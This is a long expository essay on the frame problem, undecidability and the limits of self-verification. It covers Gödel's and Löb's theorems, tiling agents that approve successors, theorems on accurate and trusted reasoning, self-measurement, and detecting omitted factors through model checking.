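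Some infinite domains are still decidable. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* describes a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage places, each with room for one item. Infinitely many items may pass through, but there are never more than k + 1 inside at once. If two situations differ only in which items occupy the places, the same moves are possible in both, so a program can treat them as one. That leaves finitely many cases, and the program can check, for example, that it is always possible to empty the warehouse, even with incomplete information about the starting situation, though the time may grow exponentially. The language for these questions can't track an item after it leaves, so it can't be used to ask whether a shipped item could come back.

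A robot can keep its theory bounded by forgetting, for instance by dropping its record of an object's location if it hasn't seen the object for a fixed number of steps. Questions about the robot's records are then decidable, but a record may be out of date if the object has moved since the robot last saw it.

### An agent smaller than its world

Dietrich and Fields start from that gap between a robot's records and the world. They consider an agent with finitely many states in an environment that has more dimensions than the agent. The agent can observe only part of the environment. They support this with a "No Full Access" lemma, which states that a finite observer can access only a finite part of a large, open environment. The proof is that the agent can use only some of its states as memory, so it can't represent everything in the environment. Strictly, this limits only what the agent can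 store at one time, so it could still access more over time, as someone with a single sheet of notepaper can read every book in a library, one after another. Still, most people would accept that a robot in the ordinary world can't access most of it.

They then define the frame problem as a problem of prediction. The agent has to work out its next state from its present input, its model of the environment and its program, which they generously assume it knows. Its next state depends on its next input, which may depend on things it can't observe. So it needs a theory of the hidden part of the environment and how it affects the visible part. This task is much broader than the technical frame problem, which is only about stating what doesn't change.

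Their theorem is that this problem and the halting problem are equally hard. One half of the proof, from the frame problem to the halting problem, treats the agent and its environment as one large computer running a program a, now in state i. The agent knows only its own part of a and the visible part of i. According to the argument, if it can't work out the environment's next state, it can't work out a or i. It therefore can't build a device that determines whether a halts on i, or recognise such a device if it finds one. Since this could be any finite agent, no finite agent can solve the halting problem.

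The other half starts from Turing's result that the halting problem is undecidable. They argue from this that the agent can't rule out halting in its next state, even if it knows the whole of i. So it can't predict its next state, and the frame problem is undecidable.

There seems to be no published reply to this proof, so the objections below don't come from the literature.

### Missing data and missing algorithms

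If somebody hides a coin under a cup, no amount of computing will tell you whether it shows heads, because you lack information that you could get by lifting the cup. The halting problem is undecidable even though no information is missing. A program that has to decide whether another program halts receives that program's complete text and input, yet no program can answer correctly in every case.

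The first half of the proof depends on data the agent doesn't have. An imaginary device that answered every halting question correctly wouldn't supply those data, just as it wouldn't reveal the coin. The two problems are therefore not equally hard in the usual sense, which requires that a solution to either one give a solution to the other.

Research on planning with a hidden state keeps these two obstacles apart. Barry, Barry and Aaronson (2014), in *Quantum POMDPs*, consider an agent that knows the probability of every result of its actions but not which of finitely many states the world is in. A program can always determine whether this agent has a way to reach its goal with certainty. For certainty, it matters only which states are possible, not how probable they are, and there are finitely many sets of possible states to examine. Suppose we instead ask whether some sequence of actions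 reaches the goal with at least a given probability, which may be less than 1. That question is undecidable, by a theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon that *A Note on Quantum Markov Models* (2019) cites. So whether the agent can see the state of the world doesn't settle whether its planning problem is decidable:

| | Decidable | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows the state | STRIPS-style planning with finitely many names | STRIPS-style planning with infinitely many names |
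| The state is hidden | Reaching a goal with certainty | Reaching a goal with at least a given probability |

### Is either half a reduction?

A device for the halting problem doesn't need to know a and i in advance, because its user supplies them, just as people can build a calculator without knowing which numbers its users will add. The reasoning in the first half would also imply that an agent can't build a device to check whether an unknown program has more than a hundred lines. But counting the lines is trivial once the device is given the program.

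The second half has a different flaw. You can find out whether a machine will halt on its next step by carrying out that step. The halting problem is hard because there is no limit to how many steps you might have to wait. Dietrich and Fields let the agent know its own program and, in this half, the complete present state, so it has everything it needs to calculate one step. It might calculate too slowly to finish before the step occurs, but that would not make the question undecidable.

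Fields and Glazebrook (2023), in *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem*, restate the second half without this flaw. They argue that because the halting problem is undecidable, no program can determine whether an arbitrary agent's method for solving the frame problem halts. This is true, but it is equally true of arbitrary methods for sorting a list, which is an easy problem. A designer can choose a method that always halts.

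A real reduction is possible under different assumptions. Suppose a room contains a computer with unlimited memory and a lamp that lights up when the computer's program stops. A robot that could predict, for every program, whether pressing the start button would ever light the lamp could solve the halting problem. Predicting the eventual effects of an action is therefore undecidable in general if the environment can run any program. But nothing in this room is hidden from the robot, and the question concerns an unlimited future. The robot might still be able to predict what will happen in the next minute, or everything that will happen in rooms without such a computer.

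### Machines with finitely many states

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, whereas the agent in the theorem has finitely many states. Suppose a machine has ten bits of memory, follows fixed rules and receives no further input. It has 1,024 possible states. If it hasn't halted after 1,024 steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. Another program can therefore determine whether it halts by running it for 1,024 steps.

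That program needs more memory than the machine it is testing, because it has to store the machine's state as well as the count. A finite agent therefore can't use this method on a machine larger than itself. But this limit comes from the agent's size, and it affects much easier tasks too. Comparing two books is decidable, yet a finite agent that reads them one after the other can't always determine whether they contain the same text, because some books will be too long for it to remember. The theorem requires only that the environment be larger than the agent. If both are finite, a big enough computer could settle every halting question about the two together.

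*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* gives a practical example of a limit on running time. The software that runs a language model stops it after a fixed number of steps, so it always halts. If an agent program calls the model in an open-ended loop, the agent is no longer guaranteed to halt. This does not by itself make halting undecidable, and a designer can restore the guarantee by limiting the outer loop as well.

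### Checking a solution and having one

Dietrich and Fields' second argument uses Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what a program computes, not how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can determine for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always recognise whether a program doubles every number it is given. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P halts on an input i. We would write a new program Q that takes a number x, runs P on i, ignores the result and then outputs 2x. Q doubles every number if P halts on i, and otherwise never outputs anything. Checking Q would therefore settle whether P halts on i, which no program can do for every P and i. The same method works for other properties of this kind.

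Let S be the set of programs that, given an action in an open environment, compute every object and property that needs updating. Dietrich and Fields equate the frame problem with deciding whether a given program is in S, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

But deciding whether an arbitrary program solves a problem is different from solving it. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it doubles its input, yet a program that doubles its input can be written in one line. Rice's theorem applies only if some programs have the property in question. If no program could solve the frame problem, S would be empty, and a checker that always answered "no" would be right every time. So this argument works only if some program solves the frame problem, which is the opposite of what it is meant to show.

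It also requires a definite correct answer for each input. If the right updates depend on something hidden, the same input can require different updates at different times, and no program that receives only that input can always update correctly. If, as Jaeger and colleagues argue, nobody can define the set of relevant features in advance, S has no precise definition and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

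### The quantum version

Two quantum systems are entangled if neither can be fully described separately. Entanglement entropy measures how strongly two parts of a system are entangled, and is zero if they aren't. The 2020 paper also argues that no finite quantum computer can determine how an agent's action affects the entanglement entropy of its environment. To make definite observations, the agent must not be entangled with its environment. It then receives only finite strings of bits, which don't reveal how the parts of the environment are entangled with one another.

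Fields and Glazebrook turned this into the yes-or-no question of whether an action changes the environment's entanglement entropy. A model of local causes and effects may be good enough in practice if it doesn't, but no such model is sufficient if it does. They also gave a new proof that the question is undecidable. The proof doesn't explicitly assume a large environment and relies on contextuality, the fact that the result of a quantum measurement can depend on which other measurements accompany it. They inferred that no finite system can establish that all the effects of its actions are confined to one part of its environment.

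This adds a physical reason why some information might be out of reach even in a small environment. But both proofs, like the first half of the classical one, go from what an agent can't measure to what no algorithm can decide. The claim about measurement also needs qualification, because physicists measure entanglement in experiments. Fields and Glazebrook reply that these experiments rest on further assumptions, such as that the two observers share a frame of reference when they compare results.

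Barry and colleagues proved that planning for a quantum system can be undecidable even when the agent controlling it knows exactly how it works. No program can always determine whether the agent can reach its goal with certainty. Their proof reduces another undecidable problem to this one, namely whether some finite sequence of measurement results can never occur.

### Two worlds that look alike

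Dietrich and Fields conclude that every solution to the frame problem in an open environment is a rule of thumb that can fail unpredictably. They cite climate change, antibiotic resistance and Covid-19 as examples of people failing to foresee side effects. Antibiotic resistance is a poor example, because Alexander Fleming warned about it in 1945, soon after penicillin came into use.

A simpler argument supports their conclusion. In McCarthy and Hayes's phone call example, two worlds could match in everything p has ever observed, even though q has unplugged the telephone in only one of them. Since p has the same information in both, any deterministic method of predicting whether the call will succeed gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. If p tosses a coin instead, there is at least one world in which p has no better than an even chance of being right. The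 argument would hold even if p had unlimited memory and a device that solved the halting problem.

More observations can rule out one of the two worlds, but the same problem arises whenever something unobserved affects the outcome. In a related result from the 1950s, Edward Moore proved that nobody can completely identify an unknown machine from a finite series of inputs and outputs. For example, a button that did nothing the first thousand times you pressed it may still do something the next time.

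How often a prediction fails depends on how common the hidden differences are. If one telephone in a thousand is unplugged, p can assume that q's is working and be right 99.9% of the time.

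## What do the theorems say about a system that verifies itself?

A consistent system that can do enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Related theorems limit how far a system can confirm that its answers are correct or determine its own state. Each theorem has exact conditions, and a system that doesn't meet them, or that checks itself only partially, can verify a good deal about itself.

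Passing one of these checks doesn't guarantee passing another. The theory in which only painting changes a block's colour is consistent, but it gives the wrong answer about a block that fades in the sun. A robot with a better theory could still go wrong if a faulty memory chip altered its record of where the block is.

### Consistency

Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a claim about proofs becomes a claim about numbers. The theory can therefore express the sentence "No number codes a proof of 0 = 1", which is true exactly when the theory is consistent.

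Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms and it contains enough arithmetic. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, stresses that the theorem has this exact scope. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, restates it as a fact about halting. A program that searches all the proofs of Peano arithmetic for one that establishes the theory's consistency will run forever.

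The shortest derivation goes through a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write `□φ` for "T proves φ". The derivation needs three facts about T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves `□φ`. (A proof is finite, so T can confirm it by calculation.)
2. T proves `□(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)`.
3. T proves `□φ → □□φ`.

It also needs a self-referring sentence. For any φ, Gödel's method yields a sentence ψ for which T proves `ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ)`. Roughly, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

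Löb's theorem states that if T proves `□φ → φ`, then T proves φ. The proof is as follows:

1. T proves `ψ → (□ψ → φ)`, so by the first two conditions it proves `□ψ → □(□ψ → φ)`.
2. By the second condition again, T proves `□ψ → (□□ψ → □φ)`.
3. The third condition supplies `□ψ → □□ψ`, so T proves `□ψ → □φ`.
4. Now suppose T proves `□φ → φ`. Together with step 3, this yields `□ψ → φ`.
5. That formula is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ and, by the first condition, `□ψ`.
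6. From `□ψ` and `□ψ → φ`, T proves φ.

Gödel's theorem follows if we let φ be "0 = 1". T is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, this is equivalent to `□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1`. If T proved that implication, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

A proof of T's consistency in T would not have reassured anyone who doubted T, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. David Hilbert had hoped for something more useful, a proof that strong theories are consistent using only weak methods that nobody doubts. Gödel's theorem rules this out as well if T contains those methods, because the proof would then be a proof in T. A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent. For example, ZFC, the standard set theory, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but anyone who doubts arithmetic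 has more reason to doubt set theory.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also limits when a system can prove that what it proves is true. For a particular sentence φ, this claim is `□φ → φ`. If T proves φ, it can also prove the claim, but the claim then adds nothing. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove it in any other case. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the same point, that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already proves the statement.

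The same argument can make standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent when self-referring sentences are added. Many logics of knowledge have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and assume that the agent knows this axiom too. Löb's argument then proves every sentence φ. Logics of belief usually drop this axiom but assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent, which is enough to derive 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* names four such logics that become inconsistent and proposes two replacements that don't.

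*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to an agent that builds another agent or rewrites its own program. Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and is considering building a successor that uses the same theory and rule. It can prove that the successor will take action a only if `□safe(a)`. To approve the successor, it must get from `□safe(a)` to `safe(a)`, so it has to prove `□safe(a) → safe(a)` for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to do all its successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building one.

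An agent can avoid the difficulty by approving a weaker successor. Suppose T0 is Peano arithmetic, T1 is T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, and so on up to T10. An agent that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9, which can approve one that uses T8, but each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper also suggests the simpler precaution of letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its program it may rewrite.

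Löb's obstacle affects only agents that insist on proof. People hire an accountant without first proving that all the accountant's future sums will be right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents that reason with probabilities don't face the obstacle. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome.

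### Correct answers

A system might leave its axioms alone and ask whether its answers are right. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a limit on this for systems that can answer a question or abstain. They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they all assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof, because of tests or for no good reason.
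- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. The proof uses the task of determining whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Let A be any system for this task, and suppose for now that A always halts. Consider this program, which can reconstruct its own text by a standard programming trick:

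```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever, and if A answers "not well-behaved", the program halts, so both answers are wrong. An accurate A therefore has to abstain, and then the program halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument to prove that the program is well-behaved, and so solve a problem that A can't.

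If A might run forever, so might this program. Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof avoids this by giving the program a record of a run instead of making it run A. The program's input is a pair (P, T), where P is a program and T is supposed to be a complete record of A examining P. The program first checks T step by step, which always takes finite time. If T is not a genuine record, or doesn't end in the verdict "well-behaved", the program halts. Otherwise it runs P on (P, T) and puts the word "Not" in front of the output. If A is accurate, every P that reaches this stage halts, so the program is well-behaved. But suppose there were a genuine record of A calling this program well-behaved. Given its own text and that record, the program would run itself on the same input, over and over, and never halt. An accurate A therefore never gives that verdict, not even with a small probability, since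 any possible run has a record.

The result also holds when time is limited. Suppose the question is whether a program halts within a billion steps. A new program runs A on this question about itself, halts at once if A outputs "no", and loops forever otherwise. If A outputs "no" after a million steps, the program halts well within the billion, so A is wrong. An accurate A must therefore give no answer unless it uses nearly all of the billion steps. Yet people who assume that A is accurate have a short proof that the program won't halt in time. The question is decidable, because anyone could run the program for a billion steps and watch. The limit comes from computing time, and it applies to finite problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a finite network.

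Panigrahy and Sharan also relaxed accuracy to a form of calibration. If A answers "halts" on some fraction p of its runs, the program's probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. Their program questions A about itself repeatedly until it can tell, with at most a 1% chance of error, whether A answers "halts" more or less than half the time. It then loops forever if A does so more than half the time and halts if less. If A answers "halts" 70% of the time, it is badly wrong, because the program almost certainly loops. If A answers "halts" 30% of the time, it is also wrong, because the program almost certainly halts. At exactly 50%, the questioning usually never ends, so the program rarely halts. A calibrated A can therefore never answer "halts", although the program halts with a probability of at least 99%. This is much stricter than ordinary calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated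 if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and one unusual day makes little difference, whereas this definition has to hold for every program.

The same method works for other kinds of behaviour, under much the same conditions as Rice's theorem. For example, a system that checks whether programs enter harmful states has the same limit if it always halts and never enters such states itself.

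### How much this limits

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as a worst case. A system could meet all three of their requirements on a vast number of interesting problems and fail only on programs that refer to it. They speculate that such programs may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. They also consider training a new system, A′, to handle the program that defeats the original system, A. This works for that program, but someone can write another that defeats A′.

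The comparison between people and the system is uneven, because the people's proof assumes that A is accurate, and A doesn't use that premise. If we gave A this premise, it could follow the same argument, conclude that the program is well-behaved, and report this. The program would then loop forever, so assuming its own accuracy would make A inaccurate. For self-audit, this means that other people can safely use a system's accuracy as a premise in cases where the system itself can't.

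People can be in the same position. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves minds are not machines, and C. H. Whiteley replied with a sentence stating that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but this doesn't make Lucas less intelligent than they are. Panigrahy and Sharan don't draw Lucas's conclusion, and they note the standard objection that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

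Charlesworth makes the related objection that most attempts to apply Gödel's and Turing's theorems to intelligent agents assume the agent never makes a mistake, but an intelligent agent may well be fallible, or even inconsistent. Gödel's theorem is about what follows from a fixed set of axioms. It doesn't apply to someone who holds conflicting beliefs, notices some of the conflicts and changes her mind. It also doesn't prevent a program from testing itself on a million sums with known answers and reporting that it got 999,998 right.

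Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem doesn't need the assumption. It states, roughly, that if an agent A can correctly deduce certain facts about how well a piece of software S solves halting problems, then A can also deduce that there is a halting problem which A settles and S doesn't. If S were A itself, A would have to settle a problem that it doesn't settle, which is impossible, so no agent can correctly deduce those facts about itself. The theorem applies even if the agent makes mistakes elsewhere, because "correctly deduce" refers only to the valid proofs it produces in a formal system whose theorems are true.

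This theorem answers the objection about fallibility, but it is still about formal proof. To extend it to people, Charlesworth needs a further assumption, which he credits to the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Even with that assumption, the theorem would rule out only a strict, deductive kind of self-knowledge. People could still learn useful things about their own reasoning from experience, such as that they tend to underestimate how long a job will take.

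### A system's own state

A system that can't deduce everything about itself also faces a limit if it tries to observe itself instead. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) proves that no finite series of inputs and outputs completely identifies an unknown machine.

This depends on not knowing how big the machine is. If a button does nothing a thousand times and sets off an alarm on the next press, the machine needs at least 1,001 states to keep track of the presses. If you knew it had at most 1,000 states, you could conclude after a thousand silent presses that the button will never do anything.

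Moore also showed that an experiment can destroy the information it is meant to find. One of his examples amounts to a machine with a lamp, two buttons and four states:

| State | Lamp | Button A leads to | Button B leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off and the machine is in state 1. To confirm the state, you have to rule out states 2 and 3. If you press A first, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and you can no longer find out which one the machine was in. If you press B first, the same happens to states 1 and 2. With two copies of the machine in the same state, you could press A on one and B on the other to identify the state. A program can often do this by saving a copy of its memory and experimenting on the copy.

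Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer who is part of the system being measured can't distinguish all the present states of the whole system. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, for non-quantum systems, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. Suppose a system consists of ten switches and three of them are the observer. The whole has 1,024 states, but the observer has only eight in which to record what it finds, so on average each record fits 128 different states of the whole. Breuer's proof also covers quantum systems, and it holds whether or not the system's changes are random.

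The theorem allows a system to contain a complete description of itself. A program can print its own full text, as the program that defeats A shows. But that text is the same on every run, whereas a measuring device has to give a different reading for each state the system might be in. The theorem also allows most practical checks. A computer that tests its memory for damaged cells has to check whether each cell works, but it doesn't have to record the whole machine's state at one instant.

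In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", in people and in everything else. They argue that any measuring procedure inside a system has access to fewer bits than a description of that procedure requires, so the system can't use the procedure to work out what the procedure does. Adding a layer to monitor that procedure doesn't help, because the new layer has the same problem. For classical systems, they derive the result from Moore's theorem by treating the system as a black box to itself.

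Moore's theorem limits what a system can learn by watching its own behaviour. But a designer can also give the system its own program, or an upper limit on the number of its states, and then it is no longer a black box. Fields and colleagues reply that, by Rice's theorem, even the program would not in general reveal what the system does. Many individual programs are easy to analyse, though. A self-model can also be incomplete without being a confabulation, because what it does include may still be accurate.

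### What a system can prove about itself

Gödel's theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic, and the logician Dan Willard has built theories with slightly less. They use subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication, and they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's argument needs the theory to prove that certain long proofs exist, and the numbers that code them are enormous. Because Willard's theories can't guarantee products, they can't prove that such large numbers exist, and the argument fails.

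Willard's theories can therefore prove their own consistency, but they do so in a single step, because one of the axioms asserts that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic produces a contradiction. Willard proved from outside his theories, using stronger methods, that it doesn't produce one in them. A reader who wants to be sure that the theory is consistent has to rely on Willard's proof, because the theory's own proof only repeats the axiom.

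Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that Gödel's theorem rules out less than people think, because consistency need not be expressed as one sentence. We can express it as an infinite series of sentences, one for each derivation D, each stating that D does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic proves every sentence in the series. Any D contains only finitely many formulas, so their complexity has a limit. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to that limit, show that every line of D is true, and conclude that 0 = 1 is not among them. It also proves that this procedure works for every D. Similarly, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, and that every proof uses only finitely many axioms.

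Artemov's argument is correct as mathematics, but it offers limited reassurance. Peano arithmetic can prove, for each derivation D, that D doesn't end in 0 = 1, but it can't combine these results into the single statement that no derivation does. A proof for every D would exist even if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. If D doesn't end in 0 = 1, inspecting D is enough to prove it. If D does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that D doesn't.

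Engineers who build proof checkers mostly trust their axioms and worry about bugs in the program. In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to verify a model of its own core, the few hundred lines of code that every proof has to pass through. Because of Gödel's theorem, he had to change the logic slightly, and did so in two separate proofs. He used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent if the axiom that there are infinitely many objects is removed. With an extra axiom that provides a larger universe of sets, he proved that the full logic is consistent.

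Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues did something similar for Coq, now called Rocq, in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020). They wrote a checker for most of Coq's core language and used Coq to prove the checker correct. The proof assumes that every calculation in the core language eventually ends, which Coq can't prove about itself because it would imply that Coq is consistent. The work is useful because people had been finding about one critical bug a year in the existing core. Such a project can't rule out every error, since a checker with a bug might accept a faulty proof that it has no bugs, but anyone who worries about this can run the proof through a second checker written by other people.

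Another option is to replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it reasons. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. An algorithm that meets this requirement comes to trust its own future judgement. Roughly, its current probability for a sentence, given that it will later assign that sentence a probability above 90%, is about 90% or more.

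If the underlying theory is consistent, the algorithm also eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction exists within a given length. That length can be any number a program can calculate, however large. The probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length stays below 1, so the result doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. These guarantees hold only in the limit. The theorems don't specify how long the algorithm takes to become reliable on a given question, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

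### Proof within a fixed language

All these results assume that a language is already given. Gödel's theorem concerns a sentence that T can state but not prove. Panigrahy and Sharan's system can represent the concept of a halting program, but it has to abstain in one case. Moore's experimenter knows which buttons and outputs to consider, and the states that Breuer's observer cannot tell apart are already defined.

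The robot whose theory has no fluent for wet paint can't state the condition it left out, and Gödel's theorem is not the cause. Suppose the theory covers one block with three possible colours and two possible positions, and the robot can paint it any of these colours or move it to either position. That makes six states and five actions, so a program can check all 30 combinations. It can confirm that the axioms are consistent, that they determine one outcome in every case, and that the robot always derives this outcome. The robot would still predict the wrong colour for a block whose paint was wet.

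## Can a system notice from the inside that it left something out?

A system can sometimes notice from the inside that it left something out, because an omission can leave a pattern in its data or make its conclusions conflict. But no check finds every omission, and the system may detect that something is missing without learning what it is.

Fauriat defends a more pessimistic answer, with an argument that we can set out in five steps:

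1. Every inference rests on a finite specification, since an analyst can track only so many variables and collect only so much data.
2. An inference expresses uncertainty only about what its specification includes. An omitted factor doesn't widen the error bars. It "does not appear at all".
3. To judge whether the specification is adequate, a system would need categories and observations that the specification lacks.
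4. Any procedure for judging adequacy is itself a finite specification of what to check and what counts as adequate, so the same question arises one level up.
5. So no system can audit its own frame from within, and adding further procedures doesn't change this.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, but step 2 is true of only some omissions. Suppose a courier predicts her journey times from distance alone. If it rained on some of her past trips, those trips took longer, so her times varied more and her error bars are wider, even though rain isn't one of her variables. If all her past trips were in dry weather, her error bars don't reflect the effect of rain at all. An omitted factor is most likely to be missing from the error bars if it stayed the same while she collected her data.

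### A coin that alternates

A coin is enough to test the rest of the argument. It lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 100 tosses. A statistician considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.5 or that it is 0.7, and both treat the tosses as independent. She starts by giving them equal probability and updates with Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. With 50 heads and 50 tails, that factor is:

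`0.5^100 / (0.7^50 × 0.3^50) ≈ 6,100`

She is now almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.5, so she gives the next toss even odds. Anyone who glanced at the record would bet on heads. More tosses would only make her more confident in her hypothesis.

Now she counts how often the result changed from one toss to the next and finds that it changed all 99 times. For a fair coin, the probability of this is 2^−99, or about 1.6 × 10^−30, and for the biased coin it is smaller still. The number of changes counts against her hypotheses because a fair coin should produce about 50. The improbability of the record proves nothing by itself, since a fair coin produces any particular record of 100 tosses with a probability of only 2^−100. She has found that both hypotheses are wrong without collecting new data or thinking of a third hypothesis.

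But she had to think of counting changes. If she had counted heads instead, she would have found exactly 50, the most likely number for a fair coin.

Some checks do find omissions, as the alternating coin shows, but no check finds every omission. If a coin behaves like a fair one for 100 tosses and then always lands heads, no test of those 100 tosses can reveal the change. Fauriat's story of the turkey supports only the claim that no check finds every omission, because nothing in the turkey's data pointed to its slaughter.

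A program can even look for patterns that nobody has listed, by trying to compress the record as software compresses files. For any fixed method of decompression, fewer than one in 500 of the possible records of 100 tosses can be shortened by ten or more binary digits, because there are so few short descriptions. A compressor that handles repetition would shorten the alternating record by far more than that, but it would miss other patterns. For example, ordinary compression software can't shorten the binary digits of pi, although a short program can generate them. No program can find the shortest description of every record.

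### Comparing a model with its own predictions

The statistician's false confidence is typical of Bayes's rule when every hypothesis considered is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that someone who learns only by this rule can never come to believe a hypothesis they did not start with. As data accumulate, the learner settles on whichever hypothesis makes the data most probable, even if it is far from the truth. If several do equally well, the learner may switch between them forever. Throughout, the learner assigns zero probability to receiving data that would lead them permanently astray.

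Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" isn't enough, because Bayes's rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't determine one. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if we could calculate this probability, including it would generally change the results substantially.

They recommend checking the fitted model instead. In a posterior predictive check, the statistician simulates many data sets from the model and sees whether the real data resemble them. If she simulated 10,000 records of 100 tosses, nearly all would have between 35 and 65 changes, and none would come close to 99. She could then reject the model without having an alternative. Physicists were in this position around 1900. Mercury's orbit and several other observations showed that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, but nobody yet had a theory to replace it.

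Gelman had used such checks in research on income and voting in the United States. He and his colleagues began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. When they plotted the model's predictions against survey answers, the two didn't match, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model failed too, especially in estimates for different ethnic groups, and they expanded it again.

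Gelman and Shalizi follow the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that passing a test supports a model only if the model would probably have failed if it had the error being tested for. Counting heads, for example, cannot detect alternation, because a perfectly alternating coin always passes.

Whether this counts as noticing an omission "from the inside" depends on what we count as the system. Gelman and Shalizi distinguish an imaginary agent that only applies Bayes's rule, and so can't discover that all its hypotheses are false, from the scientist who uses the rule and can. But a single computer program can both apply the rule and run the simulations. Step 3 of Fauriat's argument is right about a set of hypotheses, since updating never leads outside it, but wrong about a program that also compares its hypotheses with the data. Fauriat accepts that model checking can bring in new considerations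 but denies that it reduces to a closed procedure. This is fair if it means that no fixed list of checks is complete, but counting changes is a procedure that works.

### Contradictions as a warning

A system that reasons in logic can also get a warning from its own conclusions. In the scheme that McCarthy and Hayes built from `normally`, `consistent` and `probably`, a reasoner may conclude both that something will probably happen and that it probably won't. They proposed that this should trigger a search for a contradiction.

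For example, suppose that calls to people at home normally get through and that calls during a thunderstorm normally fail. If q is at home during a storm and nothing else on p's list settles whether the call will get through, p can infer both that it will probably succeed and that it will probably fail. Under McCarthy and Hayes's rules, these combine into `probably(false)`. Tracing this contradiction back to the two rules would show, without help from outside the system, that the rule about people at home lacks a condition about storms.

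McCarthy and Hayes didn't describe how the search would work, and a contradiction shows that some premises conflict but not which one to change. This conflict also arose only because p already had a rule about storms. If q has unplugged the telephone and p has no rule about unplugged telephones, nothing conflicts until p dials and nobody answers. The unanswered call then contradicts p's prediction, but p may wrongly conclude that q has gone out.

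McCarthy and Hayes also noted that a program can examine itself far more thoroughly than a person can, because it can inspect its whole memory and even simulate, slowly, what it would do. Such a program could print every fluent in its theory, but the list wouldn't show which fluents the theory lacks.

### Models of unawareness

Economists and logicians study omissions of this kind as "unawareness", which is different from not knowing whether something is true. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who didn't wonder whether her patients had AIDS, because the possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her.

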